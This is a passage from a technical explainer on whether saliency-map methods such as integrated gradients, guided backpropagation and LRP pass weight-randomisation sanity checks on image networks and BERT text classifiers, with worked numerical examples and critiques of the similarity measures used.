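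Integrated gradients has the same property because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input x and the baseline x′. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w at every point on the path, so its average is also w and the scores are

IG(x) = w ⊙ (x − x′)

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The 2018 paper prints an extra factor of ½ here, which is a slip. With it, the scores would add up to only half of f(x) − f(x′) and so would violate completeness. The slip doesn't affect the argument, since halving every score leaves the picture the same. If w is random, the plain gradient map is white noise, while the integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the image.

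The outline survives because a black pixel is identical to a black baseline, which makes zero its correct score in any network. The outline would appear with any network, so it is not evidence of what this one has learned. Only the signs and relative sizes of the scores within the outline can be such evidence, and they are hard to judge by eye.

### Edges from an untrained network

A map can also show the shapes in a picture without being multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple network that slides one small filter over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of a few filter weights, one for each nearby position where the ReLU is on.

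A one-dimensional example shows what follows from this. Take a row of eight pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and an arbitrary filter with weights 2, −3 and 0.5. At each position, the filter computes

2 × (left neighbour) − 3 × (pixel) + 0.5 × (right neighbour)

Where all three pixels are 1, the result is −0.5, and where all three are 5, it is −2.5, so the ReLU is off. At the fourth pixel, just before the jump, the result is 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5, so the ReLU is on. It is off everywhere else. The gradient of the output for the eight pixels is therefore

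0, 0, 2, −3, 0.5, 0, 0, 0

The map is blank except at the edge, even though the filter is untrained. With other weights, the ReLU might be on in the uniform regions, but the gradient there would still be the same for every pixel, and only an edge could make it vary. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but they did not prove it.

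"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, software that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector involves no trained model, so randomisation cannot affect it. Its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Multiplying a photograph by the edge detector's output also produced an image that resembled the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps.

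An edge detector, like the list of sentiment words in the previous section, can produce what readers expect to see. In a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird, which is also the part of the image the classifier should be using.

### Guided backpropagation as a copy of the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out mathematically why guided backpropagation gives sharp pictures that hardly depend on the class. They started with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a layer that computes the class logits. All its weights are random draws from a normal distribution. They proved that with enough filters and suitable scaling, the guided backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image itself:

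guided map ≈ x

The plain gradient for the same network is approximately random noise.

The proof uses the fact that a filter contributes at an image patch only if its dot product with the patch is positive, since otherwise the ReLU outputs zero. The filters that contribute point in many directions, but their average points in the direction of the patch.

Suppose that the patch has the pixel values (1, 0) and that four filters respond to it, with weights (1, 2), (1, −2), (1, 3) and (1, −3). Let the next layer's weights for the class "cat" be 1, 1, −1 and −1. The plain gradient at the patch adds the first two filters and subtracts the last two, which gives

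(1, 2) + (1, −2) − (1, 3) − (1, −3) = (0, 0)

Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms, which leaves (1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0), the patch at twice the brightness. If the weights for "dog" are −1, −1, 1 and 1, it keeps the other two filters instead, and (1, 3) + (1, −3) is also (2, 0). The two classes therefore get the same map even though their weights are opposite. Real filters don't cancel exactly, but the average over many filters comes close.

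The copy is good only if the filters are small. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 are enough to bring the error below 0.1, though fewer give a recognisable picture. A network without local filters, in which each of 4,096 units sees the whole image, gave pure noise. Even with 70,000 such units and a smaller image, the picture was worse than with 64 local filters. Sharp guided backpropagation maps therefore depend on the network's convolutional design as well as the backward rule.

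After training, the map is a partial copy of the image instead of a full one. The first layer of a trained image network responds mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and later layers filter out more of the background. This makes the maps look cleaner and more like explanations, but the filtering is nearly the same for every class.

Nie and colleagues checked this on VGG-16. For each of 10,000 photographs, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. This distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation, whether the weights were trained or random. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

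In another experiment, they loaded the trained weights only up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. The maps filtered out more of the picture as more of the convolutional layers were given their trained weights, but loading the trained weights of the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. This matches the corrected result of the randomisation test.

Dropping negative signals also causes a simpler error. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the function

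h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1, and lowering x₂ to 0 raises the output to 2. But guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero for every input, because the signal passed back to ReLU(x₂) is always negative and the method blocks negative signals.

### Other rules that lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found that the problem extends to many other methods that change the backward pass, including versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that divide relevance only among positive contributions. In the earlier example, two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to an output with a relevance of 4. Epsilon-LRP gave them relevances of 6 and −2, while the positive-only rule gives them 4 and 0.

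With this rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same one. The map then has the same pattern whichever class it started from.

A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other unit in the layer below. A map for "cat" starts with relevance (1, 0) and a map for "dog" with (0, 1).

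| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |

After five layers, the relevance barely depends on the class. On VGG-16, the positive-only version of LRP gave nearly identical maps for the "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" logits on the same photograph.

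Sixt and colleagues ran the cascade on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with residual connections, using 200 photographs. For LRP with the positive-only rule and several related methods, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even when some convolutional layers were random. These methods also gave almost the same map for the correct class as for a random one, whereas the other methods' maps for the two classes had an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8.

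Of the methods they tested that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed. It compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too, as their theory had predicted.

The name LRP therefore covers methods with opposite results. Epsilon-LRP keeps the negative contributions and matches gradient times input in simple ReLU networks, and its maps still depended on the class being explained. A common version that counts positive contributions twice as heavily as negative ones produced maps that lost this dependence. Giving the negative contributions more weight could prevent the loss on VGG-16, but the maps then became noisy. The maps seem to look clean largely because the method discards negative signals that distinguish one class from another.

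*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the unchanged maps differently. It argues that they represent the information in the input that the network used for its decision, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for each pixel. On this view too, a pixel's brightness does not measure its importance to the predicted class.

Sixt and colleagues offer three reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Nobody knows what the correct map is, so people can easily blame the network for a strange one. Pictures in the standard image collections also tend to show one kind of object each, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. For some applications, it may not matter much that a map ignores the later layers. In brain scans, for example, small local details are enough to predict Alzheimer's disease.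 Sixt and colleagues knew of only one study that had applied such backward rules to recurrent networks, and it used epsilon-LRP.

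## Do the same methods fail on text models?

The results on text models depend largely on whether the scores keep their signs. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the tests on a text classifier, signed integrated gradients maps changed as soon as the top layer was randomised. Zafar and colleagues randomised the top layers of similar classifiers and compared unsigned scores. For the gradient norm, the maps from before and after randomisation overlapped about as much as maps from two trained models do.

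### Integrated gradients on a BERT classifier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They then randomised its weights from the top down, starting with the classification layer, then the pooler (a small layer that prepares a vector for the whole sentence), then the encoder layers. Their steps end at the lowest encoder layer, so the embeddings apparently kept their trained values. They ran ten trials at each step, each with different random weights.

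They tested integrated gradients with and without its multiplier, the difference between the input and the baseline. For both versions, they summed the attributions over the embedding dimensions to get one signed score per token.

The maps were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated maps and −1 for exact opposites. The median similarity to the original map was close to zero for both versions. In the coloured example, "it is such a fantastic movie", the highlights looked arbitrary from the first randomised layer onwards. On images, by contrast, the version with the multiplier kept the structure of the picture and had almost twice the structural similarity score of the version without it.

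They also trained BERT on shuffled labels. Judging by eye, they found the resulting integrated gradients maps very different from the original model's, but they gave no similarity score.

This small study covers one model and one dataset, and most of the detail concerns a single sentence, with averages over ten sentences as a check. It tested only integrated gradients on text, so it doesn't show whether guided backpropagation, the clearest failure on images, also fails on text.

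It also measured how much the usual maps change, on average, when the input changes slightly. This sensitivity was 0.33 for the trained model and still 0.28 when every layer was random except the embeddings and the lowest encoder layer. Stability scores can therefore mislead, because a map can be just as stable when the model has lost nearly everything it learned.

### Why text has no outline to preserve

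Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference between text and image maps to summation. An image map shows a score for each pixel, so the picture's bright and dark areas can remain visible in the map. For text, hundreds of products are added up for each token, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel. They also say that embedding dimensions lack the strong structural patterns of an image.

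The table works through this for an invented token with the embedding (2, −1, 3, 1). Each row multiplies the embedding by a different gradient.

| Gradient | Products | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: (1, −2, 1, 0) | 2, 2, 3, 0 | 7 |
| Random: (1, 1, −1, 2) | 2, −1, −3, 2 | 0 |
| Another random one: (−1, 2, 1, −1) | −2, −2, 3, −1 | −2 |

The third product is the largest in magnitude in every row because the third number in the embedding is the largest. If someone drew the four products as pixels, the third pixel would stand out for each of these networks. The sums are 7, 0 and −2, and a reader could not tell from them that the embedding was the same.

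Text also lacks the black background that scores zero on an image in every network.

### A median of zero proves less than it seems to

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation on text than on images. But they base this on cosine similarity for text and structural similarity for images. When they used signed rank correlation, the median was near zero for both text and images, whether or not the maps were multiplied by the input.

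For signed scores, the arithmetic almost guarantees this result. The logit is a weighted sum of the numbers that reach the final layer, so reversing the sign of every weight in that layer reverses the sign of every token's score, and therefore of the cosine similarity. The usual random draws are symmetric about zero, so a set of weights is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. If the scores are always computed for the same class's logit, the similarities are spread evenly around zero, whatever else the map retains.

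Suppose the original map of three tokens is (1, 4, 2), and randomisation can only flip all the signs. Half the random networks give (1, 4, 2) and the other half give (−1, −4, −2). Their similarities to the original are 1 and −1, which average to zero, although the order of the tokens by absolute score is the same in every map.

The cancellation argument is still sound, but a median near zero is weak evidence for it. The average absolute similarity, or the similarity between unsigned maps, would be more informative.

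### Unsigned maps of a half-random model

Zafar and colleagues did compare unsigned maps, using the same four encoders and four datasets as in their comparison of random seeds. For the gradient methods, they scored each token by the L2 norm, which removes the signs. Their "untrained" models kept the encoders' learned weights and had random weights only in the fully connected layers on top, which turn the encoder's output into a label.

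The table shows the average overlap between top tokens across the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset, next to the average for two trained models. The overlap expected by chance is about 14%. KernelSHAP is a removal method that uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among tokens.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained | Combinations where the two differ by at most 10 points |
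|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 7 of 16 |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% | 0 of 16 |

The gradient norm does badly on this test for text models, although the plain gradient passed it for image models. This may be because, by the chain rule, a token's gradient is the top layers' gradient passed back through the encoder. If the encoder's output hardly responds to a token, that token's gradient will usually be small whether the top layers are trained or random. The norm can therefore reflect how strongly each token affects the encoder's output, and only weakly how the classifier uses that output.

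A user who wants to know why the classifier chose "negative" may therefore get nearly the same highlights from a model whose top layers have learned nothing about sentiment. The gradient norm may still depend on training, because the encoder is trained and contains most of the model's weights.

KernelSHAP's low figure means its scores changed more than those of the gradient methods, but this may be partly because its scores have signs, which random top layers can reverse. A fair comparison would use either signed scores for every method or unsigned scores for every method.

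Zafar and colleagues ran a deletion test on the untrained models too. They replaced tokens with the unknown token, in order of importance, until the predicted label changed. For BERT on SST-2, this meant replacing 42% of the tokens in the order given by the gradient norm and 49% in a random order. The gradient norm therefore gave some information about which tokens affected the untrained model's output. Zafar and colleagues recommend running this test on untrained models before treating a good deletion score as a sign that a method is useful.

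### What a random gradient keeps of the word

The next question is whether a map would keep any trace of the text if the encoder were random as well. Cancellation makes a sum smaller, but it does not make the sum independent of the embedding. Suppose the numbers in a token's gradient g are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The score g · x is then also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the token's embedding. Its expected size, ignoring the sign, is

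E|g · x| = √(2/π) · τ‖x‖ ≈ 0.8 τ‖x‖

The same proportionality holds for any gradient of fixed length that is equally likely to point in every direction. With random gradients, the sign of a token's score is therefore random, but its size tends to be larger for tokens with longer embeddings.

In BERT, rarer words have longer embedding vectors. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports an average length of 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words, 1.04 and 1.22 for the next two frequency bands, and 1.45 for words beyond rank 5,000. By the formula, words in the last band would get unsigned scores about 53% larger on average than the 100 most frequent words.

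This pattern would be faint in a single map. If two tokens have lengths of 1.45 and 0.95 and independent random gradients, the longer one gets the larger unsigned score 63% of the time, compared with 50% if length had no effect.

The pattern is much stronger if the software removes the signs before it combines the products. *GlobEnc* (2022), for example, takes the L2 norm of the products instead of their sum, so positive and negative products can't cancel. With 768 numbers of similar size in the embedding, the score varies by only about 3% between random gradients. The token with the longer embedding would then almost always score higher, and the map would show little more than embedding lengths.

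Such a chart could look sensible, because very common words are often words like "the" and "of", which readers expect to see left blank. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) connects length to meaning more directly. It found that in RoBERTa and Llama 2, the squared distance of a word's vector from a reference vector grew roughly in line with how much the word changed the model's predicted probabilities. However, the models had computed these vectors from the surrounding text, whereas a saliency map uses the input embeddings.

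### Where the derivation breaks down

Real gradients don't point in every direction equally often. BERT's first normalisation layer makes the gradient perpendicular to the centred sum of the word, position and segment vectors, and smaller when that sum is longer (see the section on noise).

This can reverse the effect. Leave the centring aside, and suppose the word's embedding has length X and is at right angles to the other two vectors, whose own sum has length Q. With random layers above the normalisation, the typical size of gradient times the word's embedding is proportional to

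XQ / (X² + Q²)

This value rises with X until X equals Q, then falls. If Q were 0.5 (an invented figure), the value would be 0.41 for a common word with vector length 0.95 and 0.31 for a rarer word with vector length 1.45, so the common word would now tend to score higher. If the software instead takes the gradient after the normalisation layer, the tokens' vectors have nearly equal lengths, apart from the effect of the layer's learned scale, and most of the trace disappears.

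*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) writes out how GPT-2's first attention layer divides each token's vector by its spread. But GPT-2 also passes the original vector along a residual connection, so the vector's length can still matter later in the network.

The relation between embedding length and token frequency also differs between models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared two versions of the language model OLMo-1B early in training. One had separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens. Its input embeddings all had lengths of about 0.8 to 1.0, so a random-gradient map of this version would show little trace of length. The other version used a single matrix for both, and its embedding lengths increased with frequency up to about 10,000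 occurrences, then decreased for the most common tokens.

Word identity can survive in ways other than through length. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for internal dimensions that separate one kind of token from others, in trained language models and in copies with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80 when trained and 0.61 with random weights, Gemma 3-4B scored 0.76 and 0.60, and Mistral 7B scored 0.84 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers. The study examined internal features, and there seem to be no direct measurements of how much word identity survives in saliency maps of random text models.

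### Running the test on a text model

The main decision is which weights to randomise, because a pretrained text model learned different parts of its behaviour at different stages. The table lists three choices.

| Random weights | What keeps its training | What an unchanged map may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Top layers only | Encoder and embeddings | What the encoder responds to for any task |
| Top layers and encoder | Embeddings | Which words the text contains, and their positions |
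| Everything | Nothing | Positions, special tokens and the network's design |

To see what fine-tuning contributed, one could also restore the encoder's original pretrained weights and add new top layers. This comparison is cleaner than that of Zafar and colleagues, who fine-tuned up to two encoder layers in some models and kept those fine-tuned layers in the "untrained" version. They suggest randomising the pretrained encoder as future work.

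The random weights should have a realistic scale. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) drew them from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, once randomising the embeddings too and once keeping the trained ones. Using both versions also helps when testing saliency maps. Random 768-number embeddings drawn this way all have nearly the same length, so any similarity between the trained and random models' maps that disappears when the embeddings are randomised probably came from the words' learned vectors.

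Normalisation layers need separate treatment. They have a learned scale and shift for each dimension, which normally start at 1 and 0. Resetting them to these values removes what they learned. Drawing the scales at random around zero would also flip the sign of many dimensions or shrink them almost to zero, making the network unlike a normal untrained one.

The maps being compared should explain the same output in both models, such as the "negative" logit minus the "positive" one. If the software explains whichever class each model predicts, some maps will differ only because the predicted class has changed.

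#### Special tokens

BERT adds a marker to the start and end of every text. These markers can distort the comparison if they get high scores in both models. Suppose four words score 1, 2, 3 and 4 before randomisation and 4, 3, 2 and 1 afterwards. Their rank correlation is −1. If both markers score 10 each time, including them raises the correlation to 0.41.

Integrated gradients can distort scores in the opposite direction, because markers that also appear in the baseline always score zero. The simplest solution is to leave out padding and report results with and without the markers. If the markers dominate the map, that is also worth reporting, since they may really affect the output.

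#### Short texts

Two unrelated rankings of the tokens in a short text will often look related by chance. For n tokens with no ties, the rank correlation between two random orders averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). The table applies this to the example from Kokhlikyan and colleagues and to average text lengths from Zafar and colleagues, counting one token per word.

| Text | Tokens | Standard deviation by chance |
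|---|---|---|
| "it is such a fantastic movie", with the start marker | 7 | 0.41 |
| Average SST-2 sentence | 19 | 0.24 |
| Average biography | 61 | 0.13 |
| Average long film review | 227 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.4 could therefore easily arise by chance in the seven-token example, but it would be strong evidence of similarity for a long review. This may be why Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that rank correlations varied more on text than on images, which have many thousands of pixels.

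Overlap scores are coarse for the same reason. The top quarter of a 19-token sentence is about five tokens, and two sets of five can overlap only by 0%, 11%, 25%, 43%, 67% or 100%. In one review from Zafar and colleagues, the maps of two trained BERT models each had six top tokens and shared only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of 20%. One more shared token would have raised it to 33%.

Averaging over many sentences helps only if the test also uses several random models, because results from a single random network all reflect that network's peculiarities. Zafar and colleagues, for instance, found that KernelSHAP's overlap between trained and untrained RoBERTa models was 85% on long film reviews, compared with its average of 29%. On those reviews, the untrained model's label hardly ever changed, even after nearly all the tokens had been replaced.

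#### What to compare the similarity with

A similarity score means little without a reference point, and three are useful here:

- Shuffling the scores within a map gives the similarity expected by chance for texts of that length.
- Comparing two random networks that share the same embeddings shows how much similarity comes from the text and the network's design. If the trained map resembles a random one as much as two random ones resemble each other, its ranking may owe little to training.
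- Comparing two trained models with different seeds shows how much maps vary when both models have learned the task.

The gradient norm's 69% overlap is informative only when compared with the 68% for two trained models and the 14% for chance. Any one pair of models trained from different seeds may happen to be unusually alike, so the range across many pairs, such as all pairs among the ten BERT models of Ferrando and colleagues, is a better reference.

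### Other tests on text, and the gap for decoders

Few other studies have applied these tests to saliency maps of text. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the comparison with random top layers, using the same attention-based maps as in its seed comparison. The maps of trained and untrained models overlapped by 16% to 27%, or by 12% to 28% after robustness training, which is less than the overlap between any of its pairs of trained models. The maps thus changed more than a new seed alone would explain, but they aren't purely gradient-based, so the result doesn't show whether pure gradient maps fail on text models.

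In *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps*, Malkiel, Ginzburg and colleagues (2022) tested a variant of gradient times input that explains why BERT considers two product descriptions similar. With trained weights, the method picked out matching words such as "denim" and "jeans". With random weights, it picked out "and" in one example and paired two full stops in another. They concluded that the method passes the randomisation test.

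However, they showed only two examples and did not measure how similar the maps were. Their variant also sets negative products to zero before summing, so positive and negative parts cannot cancel. With random gradients, its expected score would be proportional to the L1 norm of the embedding, so researchers ought to measure the traces of word identity in its scores.

There seem to be no published randomisation tests of saliency maps for decoder-only language models, which write text one token at a time. Researchers do compare gradient methods on these models in other ways. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), for example, tests maps from Llama 3.1 and Mistral models by controlling how much of the input's information is kept. This kind of test measures how the highlighted tokens affect the output, not whether the highlights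 depend on training.

Running the cascade on some decoders would raise a problem that doesn't arise with BERT classifiers. A decoder's top layer is the matrix that turns the final vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Lopardo and colleagues note that GPT-2, Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 models use the same matrix for the input embeddings. Randomising the top layer would therefore randomise the embeddings in the same step, unless the experimenter first gives the model a separate copy of the matrix. Llama 3 and the larger Qwen3 models already use separate matrices.

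## What does passing or failing a randomisation test prove?

If a map hardly changes when the network's weights are randomised, the method may be ignoring what the network has learned, but there are other possible explanations. The similarity measure may miss a real change, both networks' outputs may depend on the same part of the input, or the randomised network may still carry out much of the original computation. Conversely, a map may change completely only because it is noisy.

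### Signs and shared zeros

The early workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights gave maps similar to those of trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, examined the result for their own method on MNIST digits. They traced the similarity to two choices in how the maps were compared. The comparison used absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike, and it included the black background.

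Black pixels score zero in every network if the baseline is black. Suppose that a share k of the pixels scores zero in both maps, and that the other scores are unrelated positive numbers. The zeros tie for the lowest rank in both maps, so the maps agree on which pixels rank lowest. For a large image, the expected rank correlation works out at

3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

The correlation between two unrelated unsigned maps is 0 if they share no zeros, 0.86 if half the pixels are zero in both, and 0.98 if 80% are, which is roughly the share of black pixels in an MNIST digit. Padding can have the same effect in text. If software pads a 19-token sentence to 64 positions and leaves the padding in the comparison, two such maps will have a correlation of about 0.96.

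When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the unsigned correlation fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomised, then levelled off at about 0.4. It stayed above zero because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, which are the same for both networks. When the same digit was multiplied by two unrelated random vectors, the two results had an average correlation of 0.424. The trained and random networks' maps were therefore about as similar as two maps that share only the picture. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

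They also found that the sum of the scores approached zero as they randomised the network, because the logit for the original label fell. This drop is not visible in a picture if the software rescales every map to the full range of brightness.

Adebayo and colleagues responded in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" by adding the signed correlation, but still objected that the maps look alike to a person. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that more work was needed on how viewers interpret such pictures, and did not claim the maps were trustworthy.

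Their objection undermines the unsigned evidence against integrated gradients, but the signed result is only weak evidence for the method. As the BERT experiments showed, random weights that are symmetric about zero push the average signed correlation towards zero, even if the maps are similar in other ways.

### When both networks should highlight the same place

An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on that digit, and a random network's output will also depend on it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps may therefore be correct for both networks and reveal nothing about the saliency method. They suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and in the centre.

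They express the argument as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice M between a trained and a random network, and the map S. The task determines which images the experimenter uses and what the trained network learns, so arrows run from T to X and from T to M. The image and the network determine the map, so arrows run from X and M to S. This leaves an indirect route from M to S:

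M ← T → X → S

To block this route, the experimenter has to hold the task fixed and average over tasks. For an image x, the effect of training on the map is then

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random network. The original test is the special case with one natural task. For guided backpropagation on ordinary digits, the difference in brackets is close to zero, but it may be large for another task that uses the same picture.

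"Confounding" is a loose word for this, because the task affects how much difference the choice between the trained and the random network makes, but not which one the experimenter picks. Still, a test on one task cannot show that a method is insensitive to the model on every task.

Yona and Greenfeld built three tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere that a random one has no reason to prefer:

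- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the altered pictures. For an intact digit, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from a random network's.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
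- **Paired photographs.** They put two small photographs side by side, one from a group that included espresso and bananas and one from a group that included baboons and payphones. The label always came from the first group. A ResNet-18 network reached about 77% accuracy after further training on the pairs. In the example they show, its maps highlighted only the espresso. A random network and one without the further training highlighted both photographs.

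Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on all three tasks, so these tests give no reason to prefer either method. However, the evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, so the reader must judge them by eye.

These results are also compatible with the failure that Sixt and colleagues confirmed. Training on the new tasks can change the early layers, so the method can depend on the model and still miss the part of it that chooses between classes.

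A similar text task could join a film review to a restaurant review and give the pair the film review's label. Nothing would make a random network rely on one review more than the other, so the maps from a faithful method should change when the network is trained.

### Noise gets an excellent score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made the opposite objection, that a method can do well for a bad reason. Their main theorem concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), which for a small patch of two maps A and B is

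[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

The μs are the average scores in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance is the only term that shows whether the two maps rise and fall together. If the averages are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the index is lowest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

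C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

With C₂ = 0.0009 and a variance of 0.04 in each map, this is about 0.01. A method that drew fresh random numbers for every map would have no covariance between maps, so it would score almost perfectly. Binder and colleagues prove corresponding results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps.

A real method need not be pure noise to benefit. Suppose that every map is the sum of an outline that never changes, with variance s², and independent noise, with variance n². The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is

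s² / (s² + n²)

The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is 1 without noise, 0.5 if the noise has the same variance as the outline, and 0.2 if it has four times the variance. The noisiest method would appear the most sensitive to the weights, although none of the three maps contains any information about them.

Shattering can make a plain gradient change erratically with small changes to the network, so although the gradient isn't random, it may behave much like newly drawn noise in this test. Binder and colleagues think this explains why noisy gradient methods did so well.

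One study compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on three image networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies, one after another, and measured the fall in the predicted probability. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better on the occlusion test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although they had done worse on the randomisation test.

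Later results support this. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour and measured how quickly the class logit fell, with a higher score meaning a faster fall. On VGG-16, guided backpropagation scored 2.30, integrated gradients 1.85 and random maps 1.59. The comparison somewhat favoured guided backpropagation, because they selected its best layer on separate images but did not do this for integrated gradients.

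Occlusion tests aren't neutral either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tests produce partly implausible images, and that different ways of covering a patch give different results. Blurring also changes textured areas much more than plain ones, so a map that highlights edges in any picture might score well without depending on the network. The conflict between the tests shows that at least one of them is a poor way to rank methods, but not that guided backpropagation is faithful.

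### Smooth maps have the opposite problem

Two maps whose values are all positive and similar in size can have a high cosine similarity even if their highest-ranked features differ. For example, the maps (5, 6) and (6, 5) rank the two features in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.98.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a randomisation test on a vision transformer for medical images that produces its own map as part of each prediction. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, but the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The map failed the test by cosine similarity but passed by the other two measures.

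Changing the similarity measure does not solve the noise problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues for leaving out SSIM, but it keeps the unsigned rank correlation, which Binder and colleagues' proofs also cover. It also sets the similarity to zero when a map has the same value everywhere. LIME and KernelSHAP produced such maps on a fully random ResNet-50 because the network's output no longer depended on the regions these methods masked. The zero-similarity rule gave both methods a perfect score, though a uniform map was also the right answer for that network.

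### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also question whether randomising a network from the top should change a faithful map completely. They write the partly random network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g for the random layers above. If φ doesn't respond to some part of the input, then f cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. A faithful map should give that part a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

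In one experiment, researchers kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and drew five sets of random weights for the layers above. In the LRP maps, faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed blank. A map of the lower layers' combined activity showed a similar pattern, so those layers accounted for much of the similarity.

Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose that a random unit receives two groups of positive inputs, n_L large ones and n_S small ones, with every large input at least K times any small one. Its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

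1/2 − (1/π) arctan(K / √(n_S / n_L))

With K = 10, this is about 3% when the groups are the same size and about 9% when there are nine times as many small inputs as large ones. The regions that activated the lower layers most strongly will therefore usually contribute most to the random output, and maps that follow these contributions will still highlight them.

Residual connections, also called skip connections, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer near the top of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. The LRP map hardly changed either, because most of the relevance had passed through the skip connection. A map that changed completely would have been wrong, since the network had changed little. This argument applies mainly to randomising one layer at a time. If the output layer is also random, the logits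 lose their meaning even if the skip connections below it are intact.

#### What this means for transformers

Transformers have a skip connection around every attention layer and every feed-forward layer. In a GPT-style model, the vector that reaches the top at each position is a sum,

x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

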